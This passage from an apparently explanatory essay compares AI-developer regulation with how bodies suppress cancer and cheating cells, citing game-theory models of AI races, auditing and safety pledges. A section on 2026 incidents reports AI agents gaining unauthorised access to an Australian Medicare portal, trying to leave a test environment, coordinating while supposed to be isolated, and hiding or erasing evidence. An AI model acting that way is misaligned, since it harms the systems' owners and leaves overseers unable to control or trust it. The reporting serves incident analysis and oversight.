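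An early version of SB 813 was closer to Ball's plan. According to BillTrack50's summary, private organisations would have certified AI models and developers would have received legal incentives. The final law has no such legal protection, so developers have less reason to seek a lenient assessment, but also less reason to seek any assessment.

### Models in which enforcement has to pay

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi et al., 2024) presents an evolutionary model that includes regulators as players alongside users and developers. In this model, regulating well lowers a regulator's payoff, so regulators neglect it unless something rewards them for it.

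The researchers tested two remedies. In one, the government rewards effective regulators, which produces some safe development if AI is not too risky for users. In the other, users adopt AI only when its regulators are effective. This also works if regulation is not too expensive, but it requires users to know which regulators are effective.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) compares ways for a government to pay private auditors. Paying a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch can fail to reward thorough auditors, because developers may learn to behave safely with them and take risks with careless ones. Thorough auditors then find nothing and earn nothing. The paper recommends paying auditors regularly and withholding payment if they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found.

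Suppose a thorough audit costs the auditor 1 unit and the regular fee is 2. A thorough auditor keeps 1. A careless auditor keeps 2 unless the government finds what it missed, so a thorough audit is more profitable only if the government finds more than half of such failures. Someone still has to check the auditors, as the second inspectors did in Gujarat.

Other models leave out the enforcer's motives. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets the penalty for unsafe development at a fixed number and lets users decide how often to check developers. For example, a developer might earn 10 units each time a user adopts its product, then spend 2 on safety or skip safety and lose 1 to the penalty. If the user never checks, the unsafe developer nets 9 per round and the safe one 8. A user who checks will leave after the first unsafe round, so the unsafe developer averages only 0.9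 per round over ten rounds.

Checking therefore works, but it takes users time or money, so they gain by checking less once most products are safe. Bashir and colleagues find that safe products become widespread only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety and users still have the time or money to check occasionally. In the example, raising the penalty to 3 would make safety profitable even if users never checked. The model does not explain why a regulator would impose that penalty.

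Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, examined whether news coverage could restrain developers without a regulator. Users can pay for a news source that judges developers correctly with probability *q*, or follow a free source that is right only half the time. If all users follow the better source, safety pays when

(2*q* − 1)*b* > *c*

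where *b* is the developer's gain from adoption and *c* is the cost of safety. If *b* is 10 and *c* is 4, the source must be right more than 70 per cent of the time. If safety costs 8, it must be right more than 90 per cent of the time.

Users also have to find the news worth its price. Suppose a safe product gives a user a gain of 4 units, an unsafe one gives a loss of 6, and the better source is right 90 per cent of the time. A user would pay up to 1.5 units for the news when half of developers are safe, but only up to 0.18 when 90 per cent are. When all are safe, the news is worth nothing, because it can only lead users to reject safe products by mistake.

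When enforcement succeeds, danger seems low and demand for enforcement can fall. A salaried inspector or an auditor with a regular fee can keep checking anyway, but a news source that depends on worried readers may stop. In Correia da Fonseca and colleagues' simulations, cooperation collapsed if the news was too inaccurate or if investigation or safety cost too much.

Where these collapses occur depends on numbers that the researchers chose rather than measured in AI companies. The news sources in the media model also have fixed accuracy, so they cannot become more careless or accept favours from developers. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists the strategic interactions among companies, users and regulators as a subject for further research. Based on these models, researchers would first need to measure the cost of safety to a developer,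 the cost of a thorough audit and the chance that somebody discovers a careless audit.

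## Cancer and the ways suppression fails

Suppression can fail even when nobody has captured the enforcers, because the members they restrain keep changing. In cancer, the best-studied example, cells evolve to escape the body's controls, and the ways they do so suggest what to watch for among AI developers.

### Evolution inside the body

When a copying error helps a cell divide faster or survive longer than its neighbours, selection inside the body favours its descendants. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes cancer as cheating, in the sense of breaking shared rules in a way that benefits the cell. The word does not imply that the cell has a strategy.

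One error rarely causes cancer, because bodies have several checks on cell division. Some stop a cell from dividing, and others make a cell that starts multiplying kill itself or stop permanently. Under the multistage theory, cancer develops only after one line of cells has escaped several checks. Peter Armitage and Richard Doll found in 1954 that death rates from several cancers rose with about the sixth power of age, so doubling a person's age multiplied the rate by about 64. They would expect this pattern if a cell needed about seven changes to become cancerous.

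Suppose a body has 30 trillion cells, and each of five independent checks fails in one cell in 1,000 over a lifetime. With only one check, 30 billion cells would escape. All five would fail in one cell in 10¹⁵, so about one cell would escape for every 33 bodies. But if one mutation could disable two of the checks at once, 30 cells would escape in the average body.

The mutations can accumulate over generations of cells. A cell that escapes the first check may leave a million descendants, and any of them can acquire the next mutation, so early failures make later ones more likely.

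Checks on AI developers also need to be independent of one another. Regulators that all rely on the same company's reports are not independent, because one false report can mislead them all.

### Why larger groups need stronger controls

A large whale weighs about 1,000 times as much as a person and has far more cells that could become cancerous. If every cell carried the same risk, whales would get far more cancer than people, but they don't. Biologists call this Peto's paradox, after the epidemiologist Richard Peto. In the example above, a body with 1,000 times as many cells would have 30 cells that escaped all five checks, and a sixth check would reduce that to 0.03.

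Elephants may have evolved an extra check on damaged cells. They have 20 copies of TP53, a gene that stops such cells from dividing or makes them die, whereas humans have one copy on each of two matching chromosomes. *Trans-Scale Insights into Variability in Radiation Cancer Risk* lists these copies and the slower metabolism of large animals as possible solutions to the paradox. However, most of the extra copies are incomplete, and biologists still debate how much they help prevent cancer.

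Researchers also disagree about whether Peto's paradox exists. Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, found that larger species do have more cancer than smaller ones. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, reply that Peto predicted that risk would rise in proportion to the number of cells. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, argues that a small increase does not refute the paradox, because the expected increase is enormous. Both sides accept that something holds the risk down in large animals. Butler and colleagues conclude that birds and mammals evolved tighter control of cell growth as their body size changed.

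Rare failures add up among developers too. If each of twenty developers has an independent 2 per cent chance of breaking away from an agreement in a given year, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 per cent. Over five years it is 87 per cent. With only five developers, the chance in one year would be about 10 per cent. Each developer's yearly chance would have to fall to 0.5 per cent for a group of twenty to have a risk that low.

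The calculation assumes that developers break away for unrelated reasons. If one departure leads others to follow, the chance of a first departure is still 33 per cent, but the agreement may lose several members at once. The effect of a single departure also depends on the developer, because a small company cannot multiply its chips and staff the way a cancer cell multiplies itself.

### Five forms of cheating

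Aktipis and colleagues identify five kinds of cooperation that bodies depend on, and cancer cells can cheat on each of them. For each, the table adds a possible counterpart for AI developers and a sign that outsiders might observe.

| What healthy cells do | What cancer cells do | What a developer might do | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit their division | Multiply without restraint | Train models beyond an agreed limit | More chips in use than its declared work needs |
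| Die when damaged or no longer needed | Survive | Continue despite a sanction | The same staff, chips and models reappear in another company |
| Share food and oxygen | Draw new blood vessels to the tumour | Capture chips and electricity | Idle stockpiles, or contracts that stop suppliers serving rivals |
| Do a specialised job | Lose their specialisation | Abandon an agreed role | Fewer staff and chips assigned to the promised work |
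| Maintain the tissue around them | Destroy it | Damage shared trust | Outsiders discover incidents that it knew about and did not report |

Biologists have observed the cheating cells, but their AI counterparts are inferences, and each sign of cheating can have an innocent explanation. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 32,000 chips. A developer that declares one such run but keeps 100,000 chips busy throughout has enough capacity for two more. But it may be using the other chips to answer customers' questions, so an inspector would need to know what the chips were doing as well as how many were running.

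When a sanction closes a developer, its models moving to a new company is clearer evidence that it has survived than only its employees moving, because they have to work somewhere. A successful developer will also buy more chips than its rivals without doing anything wrong, but growth alone is a weaker explanation if it pays for chips it does not use or pays a supplier to refuse to sell to its rivals.

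Loss of specialisation is a particularly useful sign in bodies. Aktipis and colleagues report it in every form of multicellular life, and doctors grade tumours partly by how specialised their cells remain. It may be less useful for monitoring AI developers, because most do similar work and have few distinct roles to abandon. It would apply, for example, to a company that agreed to test other companies' models and then moved its testers to training its own. A public change of policy, such as Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge, is easier to detect than a company quietly breaking a promise.

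Damage to trust is hard to measure directly, but outsiders can compare when a company learned of an incident with when it told the people affected. A single long gap may reflect a slow investigation. Repeated long gaps, or incidents that become public only through victims or employees, would be stronger evidence of concealment.

Cheats may also start to cooperate. *Principles of cooperation across systems* suggests that in advanced cancers, selection may favour clusters of cells that help one another, for instance by producing growth factors they can all use. Developers that had broken an agreement could likewise pool their chips or jointly resist a penalty. A sanction that works against one developer might then fail against three acting together, so new contracts among companies that had left an agreement would be another sign to watch.

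### Spread beyond the original body

An ordinary tumour dies with the animal, which limits how long selection among its cells can continue. A few cancers have escaped this limit. A facial tumour in Tasmanian devils, first noticed in 1996, spreads when the animals bite each other and pass on living cancer cells. Every tumour of this kind therefore descends from the cells of one animal that died long ago. The devil population has fallen by more than half since the tumour was noticed. Biologists have also found a second tumour line that arose separately.

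Soft-shell clams have a similar disease. Aktipis and colleagues report that up to 95 per cent of clams in some populations have it in autumn, and say the origin of the cancerous cells is unclear. Genetic research published the same year showed that the cells themselves spread from clam to clam.

Transmissible cancers are rare partly because an animal's immune system normally rejects another animal's cells. The Tasmanian devil facial tumour spreads because its cells largely avoid an immune response. An AI developer that wants to escape its country's rules likewise needs another country that will accept it and give it access to chips, electricity and customers. If it finds one, damage to its original country restrains it less.

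If a company moves its training runs and the staff who manage them abroad soon after a new rule restricts that work, it may be trying to avoid the rule. Opening a sales office abroad is little evidence of this. Companies may also move training runs for cheap electricity, so investigators would have to compare the company with others that the rule did not affect.

### Treatment that selects for resistance

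A drug that kills most of a tumour can leave behind cells that grow into a more dangerous one. Suppose a tumour has a billion cells, of which 1,000 resist a drug. If the drug kills all the others, the tumour shrinks to a millionth of its size and may seem to have gone. After 20 doublings, however, it again has about a billion cells, all resistant to the drug.

*A Phase 1b Adaptive Androgen Deprivation Therapy Trial* argues that continuous treatment at the highest tolerable dose is often unwise for advanced prostate cancer, because it selects most strongly for resistance and rarely cures the patient. Adaptive therapy instead leaves some sensitive cells alive to compete with the resistant ones. According to *Adaptive cancer therapy*, this approach depends on resistance using energy that a cell could otherwise spend on dividing, so that sensitive cells should regain the advantage over resistant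 ones when treatment pauses.

The first trial began in 2015 at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida. Men with advanced prostate cancer took the drug abiraterone until their level of PSA, a blood protein that indicates the size of the tumour, had halved. They then stopped taking the drug until their PSA returned to its original level. *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* compares 17 of these men with 16 who had the usual continuous treatment.

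The median time before the cancer progressed was 33.5 months with adaptive therapy and 14.3 months without it. Median survival was 58.5 months compared with 31.3, although the men on adaptive therapy took no abiraterone for 46 per cent of their time in the trial. Four of them were still responding to the cycles after 53 to 70 months, while the cancer had progressed in every man in the other group.

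These differences are large, but the trial was small and not randomised. The men in the comparison group had chosen the usual treatment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. *Bringing evolutionary cancer therapy to the clinic* summarises an earlier analysis that found a smaller difference, 27 months compared with 16.5. H. Mistry raised three concerns about how the researchers had analysed and reported the trial, and Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) defended their work in *Response to Mistry*.

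Breaks in treatment alone may not be enough. *Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer* describes earlier trials in which patients had hormone treatment on a fixed on-off schedule, which made little or no difference to how their cancer developed. If adaptive therapy works, the benefit may come from adjusting treatment to each tumour's response.

Rules can also select for companies that are good at appearing to comply. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars produced up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the difference by measuring emissions during ordinary driving.

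Suppose that of twenty AI developers, ten are careful, six are openly careless, and four are careless but know how to pass a safety test. If a regulator closes every developer that fails, 14 remain, and the careless share falls from 50 per cent to 29 per cent. The rule has helped, but because every remaining developer passes the test, the regulator may believe that none are careless. The four careless developers may also grow fastest, because they avoid the cost of real safety work and can compete for the customers of the six that closed.

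A sign of this failure would be that results on announced tests improve while results on surprise tests, or the number of serious incidents, do not. The number of incidents is a weaker guide, since it can rise simply because companies report more of them.

In adaptive therapy, doctors leave some drug-sensitive cancer cells alive to compete with resistant ones. They do this because they do not expect to cure the patient, and because resistance should slow a cell's growth when treatment stops. This does not give regulators a reason to tolerate openly careless developers as competition for deceptive ones. Pretending to be safe may be cheaper than being safe, so deceptive developers would not necessarily lose to careless ones. Regulators could more usefully copy the way doctors adjust treatment to results, by changing their tests when companies learn to pass them without becoming safer.

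### How long detection took in 2026

In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI's AI agents acted in ways that OpenAI had not intended. These incidents provide evidence about detection, but not about runaway developers, which choose to break rules that bind them. A careless developer may let a system escape its control without choosing to break those rules.

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agency Services Australia runs the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed.

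| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

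OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI then took about another month to notify the agency, and that it attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". It sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response.

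The government's own systems had also missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). After the email arrived, the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Some of the delay was therefore on the government's side, but most of it came before OpenAI had told anyone outside the company.

OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that companies could decide for themselves whether to report such breaches. The government plans to make reporting mandatory and create a regulator that can impose significant penalties, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A deadline of 72 hours after discovery would have required OpenAI to notify the agency by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the breach happened.

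Hugging Face noticed the attack on it sooner. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai report in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that an agent first tried to leave its test environment around 9 July, about 11 days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers. People familiar with the investigation told them that OpenAI's systems had already shown other unusual behaviour. OpenAI said the report contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

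Outsiders learned much more once they had access to OpenAI. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days there and found that agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated and coordinated their work. Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026) adds that agents had tried to hide or erase evidence. Hugging Face could detect an intrusion but could not have seen all of this from its own systems.

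METR had already documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions. Its May report drew on private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR proposes that companies record all such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The researchers would need to run the models involved and examine their training data.

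Such investigations depend on the developer's cooperation unless a law requires access. A developer that had deliberately broken an agreement could refuse to let investigators in or destroy its records. Investigators would then have to rely on evidence the developer did not control, such as its suppliers' chip sales, its electricity use and reports from former employees.

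## The costs of suppression

Restraining competition can harm a group more than the competition would have. Enforcement uses resources, enforcers sometimes attack harmless members, and a group that suppresses every difference among its members loses useful differences too.

### Paying for enforcement

Defences use resources even when they work. A fever, for example, raises the body's energy use by roughly 10 per cent for each degree Celsius. A group can also keep more enforcers than it needs, as in the version of the macaque model where policing spreads to every animal.

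Inspectors' salaries are a small cost for an industry with large revenues. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has recently charged each operating power reactor a little over $5 million a year. Delay would probably cost AI developers more than inspection. A one-month lead was worth about $420 million to the large developer in the earlier example, so a developer could lose that much if it spent an extra month on safety tests and its competitors did not. If every developer had to spend the same month, none would fall behind the others, though customers would wait longer for better models.

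### Attacks on harmless members

The body makes T cells, white blood cells that kill infected cells or direct other immune cells, with randomly assembled receptors. As a result, it has T cells that can recognise almost any infection, but also some that recognise its own molecules. An organ called the thymus kills most of the T cells that react strongly to the body, but a few escape. In type 1 diabetes, the escaped cells destroy the cells that make insulin. A stricter test in the thymus would also kill T cells that recognise infections whose molecules resemble the body's own.

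These mistakes are common. Nathalie Conrad and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2023 that about 10 per cent of people in 22 million UK health records had at least one of 19 autoimmune diseases. In 2025, Aaron Abend and colleagues put the US figure at about 4.6 per cent, using a different list of diseases and stricter rules for counting a case.

A regulator faces the same tradeoff, and false alarms can outnumber correct ones when most projects are safe. Suppose it screens 1,000 AI projects, of which 10 are dangerous, with a test that flags 90 per cent of dangerous projects and 10 per cent of safe ones. It flags 9 dangerous projects and 99 safe ones, so one flagged project in twelve is dangerous.

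The regulator could demand stronger evidence before flagging a project. If it then caught 6 dangerous projects and flagged 10 safe ones, it would flag 89 fewer safe projects but miss 3 more dangerous ones. The more sensitive test is better only if missing a dangerous project does at least 30 times as much harm as stopping a safe one.

A second check helps with both kinds of error. T cells usually need another signal, such as a sign of infection, before they attack, and they tend to become inactive if they recognise a target without that signal. If the regulator gave the 108 flagged projects a second test of the same accuracy, it would stop about 8 dangerous projects and 10 safe ones. This works only if the two tests rely on different evidence.

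### Stronger tumour suppression and ageing

Elephants have many copies of the tumour-suppressing gene TP53, which makes a protein called p53. In 2002 Tyner and colleagues described mice with a mutation that made p53 overactive. Only 2 of 35 developed tumours, compared with more than 45 per cent of ordinary mice. But the mutant mice lost bone and muscle early, healed slowly and had a median lifespan of 96 weeks instead of 118. A likely reason is that p53 also stopped tissue-renewing stem cells from dividing.

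The mutation had deleted some neighbouring genes as well, so p53 may not explain all the damage. Other experiments show that stronger suppression doesn't always speed ageing. In 2002, García-Cao and colleagues gave mice an extra normal copy of the p53 gene, and these mice resisted tumours better and aged normally. Matheu and colleagues found in 2007 that mice with extra copies of both this gene and one that activates it lived about 16 per cent longer. The extra copies stayed under normal control and made more p53 mainly when cells were damaged, so the harm seems to come from suppression that never switches off.

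### Competition that benefits the body

B cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies, compete with one another during an infection. They gather in the lymph nodes and mutate their antibody genes about a million times faster than normal. Those whose antibodies bind the microbe most tightly get signals to survive and divide, while most of the others die. Within weeks, the body has much better antibodies.

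The body confines this competition to small areas and rewards cells for something it needs. The competition is still risky because many lymphomas begin in these cells.

Mutations in a plant's growing stem can enter its seeds, so variation among its cells can benefit its offspring. Cruzan, Streisfeld and Schwoch (2022) tested this in monkeyflowers by comparing two kinds of seed. Seeds from a flower fertilised with its own pollen can inherit two copies of a stem's new mutations, while seeds from crosses between stems of the same plant cannot. Some groups of offspring did better with two copies, probably because the stem had acquired helpful mutations. If the plants had set aside their germline early, they could not have passed these mutations on. However, the evidence comes from one species, and most mutations that affect an organism harm it.

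### Three regions of an AI race

Some risk-taking among AI developers may be useful too. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers racing for a large prize. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and an unsafe one at a higher speed, *s*. The faster developer wins, and equally fast developers split the prize. A developer that always skips safety work loses everything with probability *p*. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy earns more.

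If the prize is far larger than any other cost or income, two safe developers each earn half of it. Two unsafe developers finish *s* times sooner, so their earnings per unit of time are *s*(1 − *p*)/2 each. They do better than two safe developers if

*p* < 1 − 1/*s*

But an unsafe developer also beats any safe rival, so unsafe development can spread even when everyone would earn more by being safe. Safety spreads only if it earns more against an even mixture of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires

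*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

For *s* = 1.5, these limits are 33 and 78 per cent. The table gives one example from each region, with earnings over the time a safe race takes shown as a share of the prize.

| Chance of disaster | Everyone safe | Everyone unsafe | Safe developer, mixed rivals | Unsafe developer, mixed rivals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (low-risk region) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.90 | Unsafe development spreads and developers earn more |
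| 60% (middle region) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 | Unsafe development spreads and developers earn less |
| 90% (high-risk region) | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.11 | Safe development spreads without enforcement |

Only the middle region needs suppression. With five developers, that region extends up to 94 per cent, because a larger group is more likely to contain an unsafe developer that wins.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, added safe developers that slow down unsafe rivals as punishment but also slow themselves down by doing so. If punishment slows the unsafe developer from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher from 1 to 0.7, the punisher now wins. At a 60 per cent risk this helps everyone, since safe developers earn 0.50 and unsafe ones 0.30. At a 20 per cent risk it lowers developers' earnings from 0.60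 to 0.50.

Rewarding safe rivals avoided this harm in the simulations, but punishment was usually more effective in the middle region. A regulator that does not know the risk therefore has to choose between punishment, which is stronger but may suppress useful work, and rewards, which are weaker but will not.

### Sanctions tied to pledges

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes punishing only developers that break a pledge to be safe. A pledge takes effect only if both developers agree to it. If one refuses, the other is free to skip safety work too, so a developer can't gain an advantage over a careful rival by refusing.

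At a 60 per cent risk, two developers that pledge each receive a payoff of 0.50, while a developer that refuses can expect only 0.30, so pledging spreads. At a 20 per cent risk, refusing yields 0.60, so developers decline to pledge and continue to move quickly. The regulator does not need to know the risk, as long as developers learn from experience which choice has the higher payoff.

The scheme still needs a penalty for breaking pledges. At a 60 per cent risk, a developer that pledged and then cheated an honest rival would earn 0.60, more than the 0.50 it would earn by keeping its word. If an institution cut the cheater's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, the honest developer would win. In the simulations, false pledges became more common when punishment was inefficient.

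A weak rule can also reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general AI model and another that adapts it for a particular use. In some cases, a low minimum standard for the second company led the first to cut its safety work, and the final product became less safe than it would have been without the rule. Other minimum standards made the product safer and left both companies better off.

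### What the race models leave out

In Han and colleagues' models, "beneficial" means beneficial to the developers, because the calculation leaves out harm to the public. Suppose each disaster also costs outsiders ten times what the developer would have earned. With *s* = 1.5, unsafe development would then benefit society only if the risk were below about 3 per cent. But developers would still refuse to pledge at any risk up to 33 per cent, because their own earnings would be unchanged. At risks between about 3 and 33 per cent, the voluntary scheme would therefore permit development that harms people on balance.

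The models also assume that each developer either always or never does safety work, except for some that respond to their rivals, and that everyone can see who has broken a pledge. The three regions described above apply to a short race for a large prize. In a long race, where developers earn mainly from products along the way, careful developers can displace risk-takers even when everyone would earn more by taking risks. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* adds that less regulation is needed when some developers influence many more rivals than others do.

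Newer models differ on whether danger stops a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which racing continues indefinitely if the shared risk is low but not if it is high. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe harms all competitors equally, and raising the risk does not halt the race. A developer that holds back alone gains little protection, because it would still suffer from a rival's accident.

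Experiments have not yet tested the pledge scheme. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experimental race, unsafe development was also 1.5 times as fast as safe development, so maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent would fall in different regions of the original model. Participants nevertheless chose Unsafe about equally often at both levels. However, the payoffs differed somewhat from the original model's, and participants could not make pledges or punish rivals.

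In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI language models play the same race, along with versions for up to five players. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe choices responded differently to risk and to their rivals. Some could recall the rules but could not track the state of the race or calculate expected payoffs. Their choices are therefore poor evidence of how companies would respond to a sanction.

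### A law that slowed new drugs

Drug approval is an example of regulation slowing a technology. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, the United States began requiring companies to prove that a new drug worked before selling it. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the requirement had cut the number of new drugs from about 40 a year to about 16.

This estimate may be too high, because the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) therefore compared the United States with Britain. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain, which suggests the US law roughly halved productivity. But Britain also introduced safety reviews in the 1960s, so the comparison may understate the effect of regulation.

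The number of drugs is also a poor measure of their value. By 1984, US officials had reviewed 3,443 products that predated the law and found 1,051 of them ineffective. Peltzman had argued that doctors already abandoned ineffective drugs quickly, so the law saved patients little. The case supports the claim that safety rules can greatly slow a technology, but not the claim that the delay was a net loss.

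### Stagnation or an irreversible accident

Opponents of strict AI rules fear a similar slowdown. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises this argument, quotes US Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style regulation. Slower progress could also delay life-saving medical treatments.

Others worry more about who would control AI. Licences can favour established companies, and a single world project would leave people with no alternative if its leaders abused their power. The project might also impose one approach to safety. If every developer had to use the same test, they would all miss any problem it didn't detect, whereas competing research groups might find it.

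The opposing case is that people can recover from slow progress but not from permanently losing control of AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would take time and money away from making highly capable AI safe. Officials who feared falling behind might then accept a greater than 10 per cent chance of losing control.

Suppose a year's delay forgoes 2 per cent of everything people would gain from AI. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing everything by more than about two percentage points. Researchers disagree about how large that chance is, and a delay lowers it only if developers use the time to make AI safer. Counting future generations makes a small reduction in risk more valuable.

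Irreversibility is not always a reason for more control. A dictatorship with advanced AI might also be permanent, so a rule that prevented accidents by putting one organisation in charge could replace one irreversible danger with another. The risk of irreversible harm is a stronger argument for rules that slow all developers without giving any of them power over the rest.

### Restraining only the harmful competition

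*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition should lead AI companies to invest in preventing many kinds of accident, because customers want reliable products. But it also argues that companies are likely to neglect catastrophic risks, and cites reports that leading developers have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. A rule could therefore cover those tests and leave companies free to compete on price, reliability and research.

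A rule requiring every developer to spend the same minimum time on tests before a release would prevent anyone from gaining a lead by skipping them. A rule could also set a maximum level of risk without prescribing how developers stay below it, so that different approaches to safety could survive. Han and colleagues suggest shared safety benchmarks and joint red-teaming, in which companies work together to find ways to make their models misbehave. Companies could share what they found and still compete to fix it.

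The mouse experiments support restrictions that tighten in response to evidence of danger and relax afterwards. A regulator could let most projects proceed after a quick check and reserve long delays for those that failed two independent tests. It could also let each restriction expire unless new evidence justified renewing it, which would limit the harm from false alarms. If a danger were irreversible, though, waiting for evidence might mean acting too late, so the regulator would need to require the tests before training or release.

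## Where AI developers differ from cells, genes and workers

AI developers differ from the members of bodies and colonies in at least seven ways. Some make biology a worse guide to what will happen in the industry. Others strengthen the case for governance or only change how rules should work.

### One humanity

Fair meiosis and the germline evolved without a designer. Bodies that controlled their cells poorly left fewer offspring, and the descendants of better-controlled bodies replaced them. This process requires many bodies, but humanity is a single group. The between-group term of the Price equation is therefore zero at the global level, and selection between groups cannot replace a bad global enforcer with a better one.

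Suppose that only one in ten ways of controlling members works. Among 1,000 bodies with different controls, about 100 would survive, and their descendants could refill the population. A single world that chose its controls at random would have a 90 per cent chance of failure, and could not try again if the failure were irreversible.

This weakens the model as a forecast, because the history of life gives no reason to expect good global enforcement to arise by itself. It also strengthens the case for designing enforcement deliberately and for trying rules in separate countries first. But competition between countries rewards wealth and military power, so it may favour a government that lets its developers race.

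### Whether companies reproduce

*Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2009) gives three criteria for reproduction: a new individual appears, particular existing individuals are its main cause, and those parents are of broadly the same kind as the new individual. These criteria distinguish reproduction from growth and from the appearance of something new without definite parents.

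An AI developer that opens a second laboratory has grown rather than reproduced. When a team leaves to start a new company, it is unclear whether the old company has reproduced or some people have changed jobs. Godfrey-Smith raises a similar question about a buffalo herd that grows and splits, asking whether the herd has reproduced or only the buffalo have. Anthropic is more like an offspring than a second laboratory is, because former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, though they wanted to develop AI differently. xAI has no definite parent, because its founders came from several companies, including DeepMind and OpenAI.

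Godfrey-Smith also places populations on several scales instead of classifying each as Darwinian or not, according to O'Connor's (2012) review of the book. The table rates frontier developers on eight of these scales, using judgement rather than measurement. The first five scales concern populations and the last three concern reproduction.

| Scale | High when | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Heredity | Offspring closely resemble their parents | Low: founders can choose new policies |
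| Variation | Members differ in many ways | Intermediate: similar methods, different policies |
| Competition | One member's success reduces another's | High: they want the same customers, chips and researchers |
| Continuity | Small changes in a trait have small effects on success | Uneven: a week's delay may cost nothing or cost the lead |
| Intrinsic character | Success depends on a member's own traits | Intermediate: skill matters, but so do luck and access to money |
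| Bottleneck | A new unit starts very small | High for a company with a few founders |
| Germline | Only certain parts can found the next generation | Low: many different employees could leave and start a company |
| Integration | The parts form a single working whole | Intermediate: teams need one another but can join a rival |

O'Connor objects that a single rating can hide important differences between populations. Two populations might have the same average continuity even though every change has a moderate effect in the first, while half the changes in the second have no effect and the rest have large ones. Developers may resemble the second population if skipping a test gives a developer no advantage for nine releases but decides the race at the tenth.

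Companies differ most from cells in heredity. *The Selfish Machine* cites an estimate that complex cells make at most about one lasting error per ten billion letters of DNA copied, so a gene of 1,000 letters changes in at most about one copy in ten million. If a careful practice had a 70 per cent chance of surviving each move to a new company, it would have about a 17 per cent chance of surviving five moves.

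Practices can also spread without any company opening or closing. Researchers take methods with them when they change employers, and companies copy one another's policies, which can spread careful or careless habits quickly. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within nine months. But a company can copy a rival's published policy without copying how the rival carries it out.

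Weak heredity among AI developers mainly changes how to study them. Regulators would learn more by tracking what companies copy and where their staff go than by using models in which a policing gene spreads by inheritance.

### Foresight and contracts

Suppose each of ten developers can run a safety programme that costs it 5 units and gives every developer, including itself, a benefit of 1. A developer that runs one alone loses 4, but if all ten do, each gains 5. Among unrelated cells, selection would eliminate the first cell to make such an investment. Developers can instead sign a contract that takes effect only if all ten join. A single refusal would leave everyone with nothing, so each gains by signing.

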